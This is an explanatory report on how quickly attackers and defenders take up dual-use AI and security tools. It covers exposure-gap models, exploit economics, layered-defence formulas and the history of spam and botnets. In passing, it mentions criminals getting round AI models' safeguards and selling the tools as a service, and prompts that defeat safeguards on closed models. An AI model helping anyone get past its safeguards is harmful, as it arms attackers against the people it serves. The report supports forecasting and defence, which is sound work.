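# How fast attackers and defenders adapt to dual-use AI tools, and what this means for misuse forecasts and release decisions

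## The lags between a new tool, its misuse and the defence

A dual-use tool has features that can be used for both harm and protection. Computer security has many such tools. For example, the same program that searches code for flaws can help a company repair the code or help a thief break in. Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, are also dual-use, because a model that can write a letter to a supplier can also write a fraudulent invoice.

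Discussion of such tools usually focuses on the offence-defence balance, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders in a given domain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defence and nine that it favours offence, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about whether AI will help attackers or defenders.

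Attackers and defenders take up a new tool at different speeds, so a tool could do net harm for two years and net good for the next twenty. Anthropic, an AI company, raised this possibility about its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and attacking software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They add that attackers may gain more at first if laboratories release such models carelessly, and that the transition may be "tumultuous" in any case. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software masses of random input and watches for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of how large open-source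 projects protect themselves. However, this is a company's forecast about its own product, and the precedent doesn't indicate how long the period of net harm will last.

Forecasters should estimate a tool's net effect over a stated period, which is the harm that attackers' use adds minus the harm that defenders' use prevents. The period matters because the same tool can increase total harm over one period and reduce it over another. A forecast that compares only the final positions of the two sides leaves out the harm done while defenders catch up. Assuming that criminals use a tool from the day someone first demonstrates it overestimates harm in the early months, before they have had time to adopt it.

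### From first demonstration to protection

In an imaginary case, a laboratory shows in January that its new model can turn the description of a software flaw into working attack code. Criminals cannot access that model, but in July another developer publishes an equally capable one for anyone to download. In August one gang tries it on a few companies. A security firm notices the odd attacks in September and by November has a filter that stops them. Other gangs still copy the method, which is common by April of the next year. Most companies do not have the filter running until that December.

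Five terms describe the intervals in this story.

| Term | Runs from | Runs to | Imaginary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access lag | First demonstration of the capability | Attackers can obtain it or an equivalent | 6 months |
| Adoption lag | Attackers' access | Attackers use it at scale | 9 months |
| Attacker lag | First demonstration | Attackers use it at scale | 15 months |
| Defender lag | First demonstration | Defences cover most targets | 23 months |
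| Exposure gap | Attackers use it at scale | Defences cover most targets | 8 months |

The attacker lag is the sum of the access lag and the adoption lag. The exposure gap is what remains of the defender lag after subtracting the attacker lag:

exposure gap = max(0, defender lag − (access lag + adoption lag))

If most companies had installed the filter by February of the second year and every other date had stayed the same, the defender lag would have been 13 months and the gap would have been zero.

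The gap measures only time, not damage. The companies that the first gang hit in August suffered losses eight months before the gap opened, and the minority without the filter remain exposed after it closes. Forecasters also need to define "at scale" and "most targets" with numbers before anyone can check a forecast against events. No single threshold suits both large numbers of scam messages and a handful of ransom attacks on hospitals, though both are serious.

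The access lag depends largely on who controls the capability. Lohn describes a range of control. At one end, a few organisations hold the best models and keep others out. In the middle, companies sell access widely but have limited power to police it, since a refused customer can go to a less scrupulous seller. At the other end, models have spread so far that nobody can restrict or even observe their use. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, sit at that end because the developer cannot withdraw them. Developers can also lose control of closed models through theft, leaks or prompts that defeat the safeguards, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). It notes that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request.

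Even without a leak, the cost of reproducing a given level of performance drops quickly once someone has reached it. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" (*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*). That buffer may now be short. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warned that it is no longer safe to assume that hostile actors trail the frontier by many months, because researchers had already reproduced many of Mythos's flaw-finding techniques with cheap open-weight models. The researchers' success is evidence about the access lag, but not about the adoption lag, since it doesn't show how quickly attackers will use these techniques.

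An access lag could be negative. Lohn raises the possibility that governments, with classified data and tools of their own, lead in offensive uses of AI without leading in AI generally. If so, the first attacker would have the capability before its first public demonstration.

Developers use staged release to try to shift these dates. They give a model to chosen users first, or offer weaker versions, and release it to everyone else later. Done well, this delays attackers' access while defenders start work. It can't stop a rival from publishing an equivalent model in the meantime.

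### One flaw and its dates

Software security offers the clearest real example, because people in the field have long recorded the date of each step. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or method for using it, and exploitation "in the wild" means use in a real attack. Once a flaw is public, it normally receives an entry, called a CVE, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures register.

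*Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traces one such case, a flaw in the mail server Apache James. The repaired version, 3.0.1, appeared in a public software repository on 19 October 2017. The project announced the security release at 23:14 that night, and the same version reached GitHub shortly before six the next morning. The developers had finished their part within about a day, but attackers could now learn from the announcement that older versions had a flaw, and each older server remained vulnerable until its owner installed 3.0.1.

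In this case, knowledge of the flaw corresponds to the tool. Finding the flaw is the first demonstration, and disclosure makes that knowledge available to attackers in general. The vendor's patch is the working defence, but the defender lag ends only after most users have installed it. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) similarly treats a flaw as a threat until the patch is fully deployed, rather than only until it is released.

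A flaw is sometimes made public before a fix is available. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) tracks flaws in packages from Maven, a repository of software components that other programs build on. For 106 of these flaws, the repaired version came out after the flaw had appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database, so projects that relied on the component knew about the flaw but had no fix to install.

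The time to exploit is the number of days from a flaw's public disclosure to the first evidence of its use in an attack. An attack that begins before disclosure is a zero-day attack, and one that begins after it is an n-day attack. Bilge and Dumitras use disclosure as the dividing line, but other sources use different ones, which can change a count. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), uses the vendor's fix instead. If a flaw becomes public on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday and the vendor issues a patch on Friday, the attack is a zero-day by the NCSC's definition but an n-day by the disclosure definition. Bengio and colleagues use a third test, whether the software's provider knew of the flaw.

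### First use and use at scale

The date when misuse is first seen is easy to confuse with the date when it reaches scale. Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers running the security company Symantec's products and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Fifteen of the flaws were each used against fewer than 1,000 of those computers. After disclosure, the number of distinct malicious files using the flaws rose by a factor of up to 100,000. File counts are an imperfect measure because criminals repackage the same attack to get past filters, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging alone could explain so large a rise. The data date from 2008 to 2011 and are no guide to present speeds, but they show that misuse can begin long before it reaches scale. The average attack had gone on for 312 days before the flaw became public.

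In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, separate the publication of attack code from observed attacks and never count a proof of concept as exploitation. They treat each recorded exploitation date as the day evidence appeared, and the attack itself may have started well earlier.

The other pair is the date a defence first exists and the date an organisation has it in place. A 2015 framework that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy adapt lists "vendor solution" and "solution implemented" separately, and measures an organisation's own exposure as the time between them. Outsiders can usually find the first date, but the second differs between organisations and hardly ever becomes public.

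Treating the first sighting of an attack as the start of its use at scale makes the attacker lag too short and the exposure gap too long. Treating a patch's release date as the date systems are protected makes both the defender lag and the gap too short. An analyst who makes both errors might still come close to the true gap, but only by luck, because the errors may differ in size.

Patches are only one kind of defence. Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain that runs from a capability's development through its diffusion and use to a first harm and then its wider impact. Society can intervene at several points along this chain. Against phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract passwords or secrets, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, install software that flags suspicious mail, or plant false documents so that a successful thief learns less. Each of these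 measures has its own invention date and comes into general use only later.

### Whose speed

The lag between a new tool and its misuse varies among attackers because they want different things. Mass fraudsters message very many people and make their money from the few who answer. They could write such messages before language models existed, so they will probably change methods when a new tool lowers the cost per victim or raises the share who pay. Business email compromise, in which the sender poses as a colleague, manager or supplier, takes more care for each target, and a fluent, well-informed message is more valuable there.

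Skilled criminal groups matter partly as suppliers. The NCSC thought it highly likely that they would find ways around the safeguards on AI models and sell the resulting tools "as a service" to novices. If so, the adoption lag for thousands of unskilled users may depend on how long a few skilled groups take to build working tools.

States have the least need to wait. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, notes that they have long been able to find or buy zero-days. They may also never operate at the scale fraudsters do. A spy service that wants one ministry's files has good reason to avoid notice, and Lohn observes that attackers deliberately do some of their work slowly to avoid setting off alarms. For this kind of attacker, the date of first use may be the one that matters.

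Uplift, or how much a tool improves what a person could already do, also differs among these groups. Researchers measure it by giving some people a model and others only a baseline such as ordinary internet access, and comparing their performance. In January 2024 the NCSC assessed uplift separately for highly capable states, a middle group that included organised crime, and less-skilled hackers. The separation is sensible because a novice who improves greatly can still be far less dangerous than an expert who improves a little.

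Defenders differ at least as much. Large technology firms have security teams working around the clock and repair software that millions of other people run. Small organisations cannot afford such teams or the best specialists, yet Lohn points out that they make up much of critical infrastructure, such as water and transport. Patches may sit unused there. In a 2024 survey cited by IAPS, of 150 respondents from organisations running industrial equipment, just under half named a shortage of staff or expertise as a barrier to patching, and about as many named the fear of halting operations. The NCSC expected a "digital divide" by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that do not. Since the defender lag runs until most targets have protection, the slower organisations largely determine its length.

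### What the evidence records

Bengio and colleagues find that individual cases of criminal misuse of AI are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe such misuse is. Each available record covers a different part of the timeline.

Histories of spam and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) cover the longest period, from early trials to defences in general use, but they predate generative AI. Registers of exploited flaws record when each flaw was disclosed and when evidence of an attack first appeared, but usually not whether the attacker used an AI model. Criminal forums show what people ask about, boast of and offer for sale, which is better evidence of interest than of use. Malicious emails are evidence of actual use and are available in large numbers, but researchers have to infer from the text whether a machine wrote them.

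AI companies publish reports on customers they have caught misusing their services. These can describe an operation in detail, but they leave out attackers the company missed and anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines. For defenders, Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, provides the dates when participants found flaws, when they told the software's maintainers, and when fixes came out. Other records are needed to show whether users then installed the fixes.

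## Models of attacker delay and defender speed

How much an exposure gap matters depends on how much harm attackers do while it lasts and how much good the defences do afterwards. The calculation below is illustrative and uses invented numbers. A unit of harm could stand for a million dollars of losses.

Suppose attackers using a new tool at scale would add 100 units of harm a month, and mature defences would stop 80 of them. The tool also helps defenders against older kinds of attack, which removes 40 units a month of harm that predates the tool. Once both sides have fully adapted, the tool adds 20 units of harm a month and removes 40, for a net benefit of 20.

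Attackers reach scale in month 3 after the first demonstration, and defences cover most targets in month 15. During this 12-month exposure gap, the tool adds 100 units of harm a month and prevents none, adding up to 1,200 units. The tool then has a net benefit of 20 units a month, which takes 60 months to offset the earlier harm. Its cumulative effect therefore stays harmful until month 75, more than six years after the first demonstration.

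A developer could shorten the gap by giving the tool to defenders at once and to everyone else six months later. Attackers would reach scale in month 9, while defenders would still finish in month 15. The gap would last six months and cause a loss of 600 units, which the later benefits would offset in 30 months. This assumes that all the defenders who matter get early access.

Holding the tool back from everyone for six months helps much less. Attackers again reach scale in month 9, but defenders also start six months late and finish in month 21. The gap is still 12 months and the loss is still 1,200 units. A general delay would help if defenders could use the time to prepare without the tool, for instance by installing patches they had put off.

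Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gets a similar result from a formal model in which an attacker and a defender each choose how much to invest in AI. If the model has only one equilibrium, both sides reach it however late the defender starts, but a late defender suffers more breaches on the way.

The time needed to offset the original loss depends heavily on how good the mature defences are. If they stopped 70 units of the new harm instead of 80, the net benefit would be 10 units a month and offsetting the loss would take ten years. If they stopped only 60, defenders would never offset it. Some tools may be like this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable one may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker model. Even if defences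 did stop 80 units, offsetting the loss would take 60 months, which is a long time in AI, and another tool could open a new gap before then.

### Gradual adoption

Real attackers and defenders don't all arrive on one day. Let *a* be attackers' use of the tool as a share of its eventual level, and *d* the share of targets with the new defences. The same assumptions then give:

net harm per month = 100*a* − 80*ad* − 40*d*

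The middle term contains both *a* and *d* because defences can stop new misuse only where it occurs. When *a* and *d* both equal 1, the result is −20, the same settled benefit as before.

If attackers' use instead rises linearly from zero in month 0 to its full level in month 6, and coverage rises linearly from zero in month 0 to every target in month 30, net harm peaks at 76 units in month 6. Both still reach their halfway marks on the original dates, month 3 for attackers and month 15 for defenders. The accumulated loss is 966 units, less than the original 1,200, because some defences are already working during the first year.

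However, the tool causes net harm until month 25, ten months after defences have reached half of all targets. With attackers at full strength, the tool adds 100 units of harm a month, and complete coverage would prevent 120. Coverage must therefore reach five-sixths before the harm prevented equals the harm added. In month 15, the tool still adds a net 40 units. A forecaster who defines "most targets" as half of them will see the exposure gap close well before the net harm stops.

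Gradual adoption also makes a head start slightly less valuable. Delaying the attackers' whole adoption curve by six months saves 504 units, compared with 600 when adoption is sudden, because defences would have blocked some of the misuse that the delay prevents anyway.

A straight line probably overstates how fast defenders progress. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes that the unprotected share of computers shrinks by a constant proportion in each period, so progress is fast at first and then slows. It cites an earlier study in which patching 90% of vulnerable systems could take more than six months. If coverage follows such a curve and still passes one half in month 15, it doesn't reach five-sixths until month 39.

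| Case | Attackers at scale | Defences cover most targets | Largest accumulated loss | Loss repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden adoption | Month 3 | Month 15 | 1,200 | Month 75 |
| Sudden, defenders get the tool six months early | Month 9 | Month 15 | 600 | Month 45 |
| Sudden, everyone gets it six months late | Month 9 | Month 21 | 1,200 | Month 81 |
| Straight-line adoption | Month 3 | Month 15 | 966 | Month 76 |
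| Straight-line attackers, defenders with a slow tail | Month 3 | Month 15 | 1,109 | Month 115 |

The slow tail of defenders adds more than three years to the time before the tool's benefits offset its earlier harm, but it doesn't change either of the dates that define the exposure gap. Nobody knows both lags exactly, and even a forecaster who did would still need to know how long the slowest defenders take.

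### The work-averse attacker

The calculation takes the attacker lag as given. Allodi and colleagues offer an explanation for it, at least for attackers who want to break into as many computers as possible and don't care whose they are. Allodi and colleagues assume that these attackers avoid work, so they won't build or buy a new exploit while the old one still brings in enough money. Much security advice assumes instead that such attackers will sooner or later use every flaw they can.

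The main reason is that a new exploit has a large fixed cost. Somebody has to study the flaw, write code that uses it and make that code reliable, all before earning anything. Keeping an old exploit going takes little work, since attackers can automatically disguise it from antivirus programs in minutes, and the income from it declines slowly as people patch their computers. An attacker's best plan is therefore to keep using an old exploit for a long time before developing a new one, then repeat the cycle.

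An attacker who thinks only about the next update should make it at time *T\**:

*T\** = (1/δ) × ln[ *C*/*r* − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ_new − θ_old) × *N* ]

*C* is the cost of developing the new exploit and *r* is the revenue from each compromised computer, so *C*/*r* is the number of computers the attacker must compromise to cover that cost. *N* is the total number of target computers. The old exploits work on a share θ_old of them, and the old and new exploits together work on a share θ_new. Users patch at rate λ, and the discount rate δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer if the new exploit costs more to develop, and less if it makes more additional computers reachable. Allodi and colleagues estimate a minimum wait of roughly 100 to 400 days, using discount rates common in economics.

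Three predictions follow from the model. Mass attackers should use only one exploit for each version of a program, because exploiting a second flaw in the same version reaches no new computers. They should also mostly choose flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to start exploiting new ones.

To test these, Allodi and colleagues used Symantec attack records from the same data-sharing programme that Bilge and Dumitras used to study zero-days. The records cover more than a million computers whose owners had agreed to share data. The researchers matched each type of attack to the flaw it used. They then paired successive attacks on the same computer, measuring the time between them and checking whether both used the same flaw. The 2021 paper analyses about 2.3 million records of such pairs.

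Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind in every category of software. For plug-ins such as Flash Player, attacks on a different flaw usually targeted a different version of the program too, as the model predicts. Results for server software were mixed. Attackers often used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which seemed to contradict the model, but a single pair of flaws accounted for this. The published attack code for one was little more than a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no extra work.

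An earlier version of the work, Allodi and Massacci's *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), used records from July 2009 to July 2012 and found that attackers at large took about two years to replace an old attack. About 800 days passed after a first attack before the next one was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one. Even after 1,000 days, about 20% of follow-up attacks still used the original flaw.

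Support for the prediction about easy flaws is less direct. When the second attack in a pair used an easily exploited flaw, it tended to hit fewer machines. Allodi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that an exploit that takes less effort needs fewer victims to be worthwhile, but other explanations would also fit. In their fullest regression, every coefficient had the predicted sign, but the model explained only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

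Allodi and colleagues also consider two rival explanations for the long delays. The first is that only a handful of people can write working exploits, and they may be too busy to produce them faster. The researchers think this is hard to reconcile with the competitive underground markets in which many sellers trade exploits. The second is that attackers may struggle to find reliable suppliers for the other parts of an attack, an explanation the researchers consider hard to test. The data cover attacks on only one company's customers and can't be used to link attacks to particular people, and the 2015 analysis covers just 120 flaws and leaves out Windows itself. The data also end more than a decade ago, so recent exploitation records are a better guide to present speeds.

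The model doesn't cover spies or other attackers who care about one particular target. It also doesn't include defenders who react to attackers, because patching happens at a fixed rate.

### When better defence speeds up attackers

If attackers compare a new tool with their old ones, the attacker lag depends partly on how well the old ones still work. Suppose a gang expects its current exploit to earn $50,000 over the next few months. A new one would earn $80,000 but cost $40,000 to build, leaving $40,000, so the gang keeps the old one. If a security firm then releases a filter that cuts the old exploit's earnings to $30,000, the new exploit becomes the better choice even though it hasn't improved.

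The same reasoning should apply to AI tools. If email filters get good at catching scam messages copied from templates, fraudsters have more reason to pay for a language model that writes a new message each time. In the worked calculation, the head start for defenders moved attackers from month 3 to month 9. If better filters against old scams then moved them to month 7, the saving would drop from 600 units to 400. The filters would still be worth having if they prevented enough of the old fraud, but a forecaster shouldn't add their benefit to that of the head start as if the two were independent.

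Allodi and Massacci have some evidence for this effect. The median time before an attack on a new flaw was 117 days for server software, 214 for Internet Explorer and 454 for plug-ins. They expected that order because administrators patch servers regularly, Microsoft sent out browser updates automatically, and users seldom updated plug-ins. But they had no direct figures on how quickly people updated each type, and the difference between servers and Internet Explorer was only weakly significant. Servers may also attract new exploits faster because they are more valuable.

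In the 2021 paper's formula, the patching rate applies to both the old exploit and the new one, so faster patching makes a new exploit less worth building, and attackers wait longer to build one. On this reading, attackers switch sooner when a defence hurts the old method but doesn't affect the new one.

In two other models, defence can also provoke attackers, at least up to a point. In Bono's, AI helps an attacker in two ways. It makes attacks stronger whatever the target does, and it wears down defences the target has already deployed. The second benefit grows with the amount of defence deployed, so if adopting AI has a fixed cost, enough defensive investment can make adoption worthwhile for the attacker. Bono thinks this describes how the AI arms race began rather than how it will continue, since the cost of adoption is now close to zero.

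Ebel and Mitra, in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), find that as the defender spends more, an attacker's best level of effort first rises, then falls, and drops to zero at what they call the "Price of Deterrence". A small improvement in defence could therefore bring more attacks.

AI might also remove the fixed cost of developing an exploit, which the work-averse attacker model relies on. Allodi and colleagues note that if development costs fall to nothing, their model reverts to the all-powerful attacker assumed in older security advice, who has no reason to leave any useful flaw alone. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 post that follows a review of Claude Mythos Preview written with the research group Epoch AI, predicts something close to this. In 2025 about 4,000 new flaws were rated "critical", while the US cybersecurity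 agency CISA added only about 240 to its catalogue of flaws known to be in use by attackers. The post attributes most of that difference to attackers' lack of time and predicts that AI exploit-writing will erase it. The comparison is rough, because not every critical flaw is worth attacking and CISA doesn't see every attack, but the argument about labour follows from the work-averse model.

### Speed during an attack

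Attackers' speed includes how quickly they adopt a tool and, once inside a network, how quickly they move compared with how quickly defenders notice them. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) studies the comparison between movement and detection, as well as the effect of large numbers of attacks.

At present, most large-scale attacks repeat themselves. If a worm sends the same malicious code to a company a million times and the firewall stops it once, the firewall will stop it every time. AI could make each attempt different, so that the millionth has a fresh chance of success. Defenders usually have several layers, such as passwords, firewalls and programs that look for odd behaviour. If each layer fails with probability *p*, an attempt gets through all *n* layers with probability *p*^*n*. The chance *L* that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds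 is:

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*

With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about one chance in a thousand of producing a breach.

In a second version, every layer eventually gives way, but each one delays the attacker and gives defenders time to detect the intrusion. Let τ be the time an attacker needs to get past one layer, and λ the rate at which defenders detect intruders. The formula becomes:

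*L* = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ*n*))^*N*

The product λτ measures defenders' speed relative to attackers'. It equals 1 when defenders take, on average, as long to detect an intruder as the intruder takes to get past one layer. For a target with 20 layers, the formula gives these results:

| Case | Relative speed λτ | Attempts | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 million | 0.2% |
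| A hundred times as many attempts | 1 | 100 million | 19% |
| Defenders' relative speed drops by 23% | 0.77 | 1 million | 19% |
| Defenders' relative speed halves | 0.5 | 1 million | Almost 100% |

If defenders' speed relative to attackers falls by slightly less than a quarter, the damage is as great as from a hundredfold increase in attempts. More attempts multiply a very small chance of success, while a drop in relative speed raises the attacker's chance of getting through each of the 20 layers, and those increases compound. Defenders could offset the hundredfold increase in attempts with five more layers, but they would need 20 more to offset a halving of their relative speed.

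If AI makes both sides faster by the same factor, λτ stays the same. Attackers can then fit more attempts into a month, but a few extra layers are enough to compensate. Lohn is unsure whether relative speed will change. Automated tools already scan networks quickly, phishers still have to wait for a person to open the message, and defenders can add delays, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions.

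During an exposure gap, however, attackers probably do gain speed relative to defenders, because the new tool gets them past each layer faster while a company without the new defence detects them no faster than before. If the tool halves τ, such a company moves from the top row of the table to the bottom row and stays there until it doubles its detection rate. The tool can therefore give attackers a decisive advantage that would cancel out once both sides had it.

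Lohn also considers attackers who learn. Once an attacker breaks a layer, it stays broken for that attacker, but every attempt risks detection. If 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection, the chance that at least one attacker breaks through every layer is just under 5%. Doubling the number of attackers raises that chance to about 9%, while doubling the number of layers cuts it to about one in 50 million.

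These results are encouraging for defenders, but they depend heavily on the layers being independent. A stolen administrator password might open several layers at once, so 15 products would give much less than 15 layers of protection. Some systems have few layers, and Lohn mentions web services that attackers can reach directly. The model also covers only one target whose defences are already in place, so it leaves out the time the target took to buy and install them. It also leaves out an advantage for defenders, which is that a patch or password change made after one attack can stop other attackers too.

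### Growing investment on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that in some kinds of conflict, increased effort by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model of software flaws is simple. A system has *N* flaws. In a given period the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each searching at random and independently of the other. A flaw is useful to the attacker as a zero-day only if the defender has missed it. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of zero-days is:

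*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days, because the defender has probably found a different flaw. The expected number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight each and zero at ten each. When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, which helps the attacker, but with enough effort the defender finds nearly all the flaws and leaves the attacker few to use.

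Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together produce this pattern. Full coverage must make a point safe, and with enough investment the defender must be able to cover every point fully. At lower investment, the attacker must be able to find a point with weaker coverage. The success of the whole attack must depend on success at individual points. Ground invasions meet these conditions because a large enough army can hold a whole border. Missile defence probably doesn't, because a ship can launch only so many interceptors before they get in each other's way. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, then on average two missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and 20 get through when a hundred face a hundred, so more investment on both sides only helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing for future work, so their result for software flaws may not hold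 for scam messages.

The model's biggest omission for the present question is time, since both sides make all their investments at once in a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds wouldn't change the basic pattern, but they had not examined this in depth. Until both sides have adopted a new tool, though, the order in which they adopt it can matter far more than how much they invest in total. Suppose an AI tool lets whoever has it find eight of the ten flaws instead of two. The attacker has 1.6 zero-days before the tool exists and 1.6 again after both sides adopt it. If only the attacker has adopted it, the attacker has 6.4, and if only the defender has, the attacker has 0.4.

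The assumption that the two sides search independently may also be too pessimistic. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defence. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* describes this overlap as likely when attackers and defenders use the same AI model on the same code, though attackers can look where they expect defenders not to have looked. Attackers using older tools have concentrated on code that public reports show nobody has fuzzed.

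The same post argues that AI is now moving software security from the low end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve towards the high end. Its author guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, an attacker who found every flaw in a system with ten severe flaws would have only two or three zero-days. But this is one person's guess, and it covers only code that somebody chose to review. The author still expects a rough 2026 and 2027, because each patch reveals a flaw to attackers and many users install patches slowly. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops mattering as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice it may remain on thousands of machines as an n-day.

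Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that reasoning about investment on both sides assumes defenders will invest soon enough. They call firms that fail to do so "trailing-edge organizations", and cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

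Such firms may have been making a sensible bet, because skilled attackers were scarce and a small company with little to steal wasn't worth their time. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will make attacking such a company cheap enough to be worthwhile. They also observe that these firms tend to increase security spending sharply only after a successful attack. For these firms, the defender lag may not start until the damage has begun, which makes the slow tail in the gradual calculation more realistic than the straight line.

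## Case histories: spam and botnets before generative AI

The worked calculation used invented dates, but the history of spam and botnets can provide real ones, because attackers and defenders have fought over both in public for decades. Spam is unsolicited bulk email, and spammers have sent much of it through botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines.

### Filters and spammers' answers

In May 1978 a salesman at the computer maker DEC sent an advertisement to about 400 people on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. By 2003, some 25 years later, filtering companies were classifying about half of all email as spam. Spam took that long to reach this scale mostly because few people had email in the early years.

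An early defence against spam was the blacklist, a shared list of spam-sending addresses that mail servers use to refuse messages. According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), blacklists pushed spammers to send messages through other people's computers, which had no record of spamming, and this drove the creation of modern large botnets.

Statistical filters classify mail by its words instead of its sender. They count how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combine the evidence from all the words in a new message. If a word appears in 20% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, finding it multiplies the odds that the message is spam by 200. Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft published this approach in 1998. It caught on only after August 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham reported in his essay *A Plan for Spam* that his filter missed fewer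 than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. Mozilla's mail program included a statistical filter by March 2003. The idea took about four years to get from research to Graham's essay, and seven more months to reach a product anyone could install.

Spammers responded by misspelling telltale words and padding their messages with innocuous ones. In January 2003, five months after the essay, the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented a catalogue of such tricks at a conference at MIT. Spammers had devised some of these tricks to evade older filters that looked for fixed keywords. A misspelling helps only until users have marked a few messages containing it as spam. It then becomes better evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because honest senders hardly ever use it.

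Putting the text in an image worked for longer, since most filters couldn't read text in images. Image spam surged in 2006, about four years after Graham's essay, and had mostly faded by the end of 2007. Spammers may have waited that long because easier tricks still brought in enough money, which would fit the work-averse attacker model.

### Twelve million emails per sale

To find out what spam earned, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet that advertised an online pharmacy, among other things. Storm's operators used some hijacked computers to relay instructions to the rest. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the pharmacy's site. The copy took no payments, and the researchers counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale.

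Over 26 days in spring 2008, the bots under study tried to send pharmacy spam to 347.6 million addresses. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of the messages. These led to 10,522 visits to the shop and 28 sales, or one sale for every 12.4 million attempted messages.

The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. Hiring someone to send spam reportedly cost a little under $80 per million. The pharmacy would probably have kept about half of the revenue, so a spammer paying that price would have spent about 20 times their share of the revenue. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves. The owners' main cost would then have been the labour of building and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guessed was equivalent to two or three good programmers.

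Each additional message costs such a business almost nothing, so sending more is nearly always worthwhile. The researchers estimated that they had observed 1.5% of Storm's network. At full scale, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day. But revenue was only $7.86 per million messages, so a tool that cost even a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would have used up all of it unless the tool attracted more buyers. The same calculation applies to spam written by language models.

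These figures come from one campaign, and Kanich and colleagues caution strongly against applying their rates elsewhere. With only 28 sales, the underlying average could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 40, allowing for chance alone.

More than five years after Graham's essay, Storm's income seems to have come largely from recipients whose mail providers had been slow to adopt effective filters. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about 7 in 100,000 pharmacy messages into the inbox, Yahoo about 2 and Hotmail none. Yet about 3 in every 100,000 targeted addresses produced a visit to the shop. If every recipient's filter had been as good as Gmail's, more than four in ten of the messages that reached an inbox would have had to produce a visit. That is implausible, so most visitors probably had weaker filters, though some may have gone looking in their spam folders. Kanich and colleagues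 also found many small mail domains that appeared to have no effective protection.

### The McColo shutdown

On 11 November 2008 two internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company in California, after the Washington Post showed them evidence about its customers, who included the controllers of six major botnets. The hijacked computers in those botnets still worked but no longer received commands.

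Estimates of how much spam fell after the shutdown differ. Google's *2008: The year in spam* (2009) reports that spam fell by 70% in the business email Google filtered. The security company IronPort measured a 41% drop the day after the shutdown, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*.

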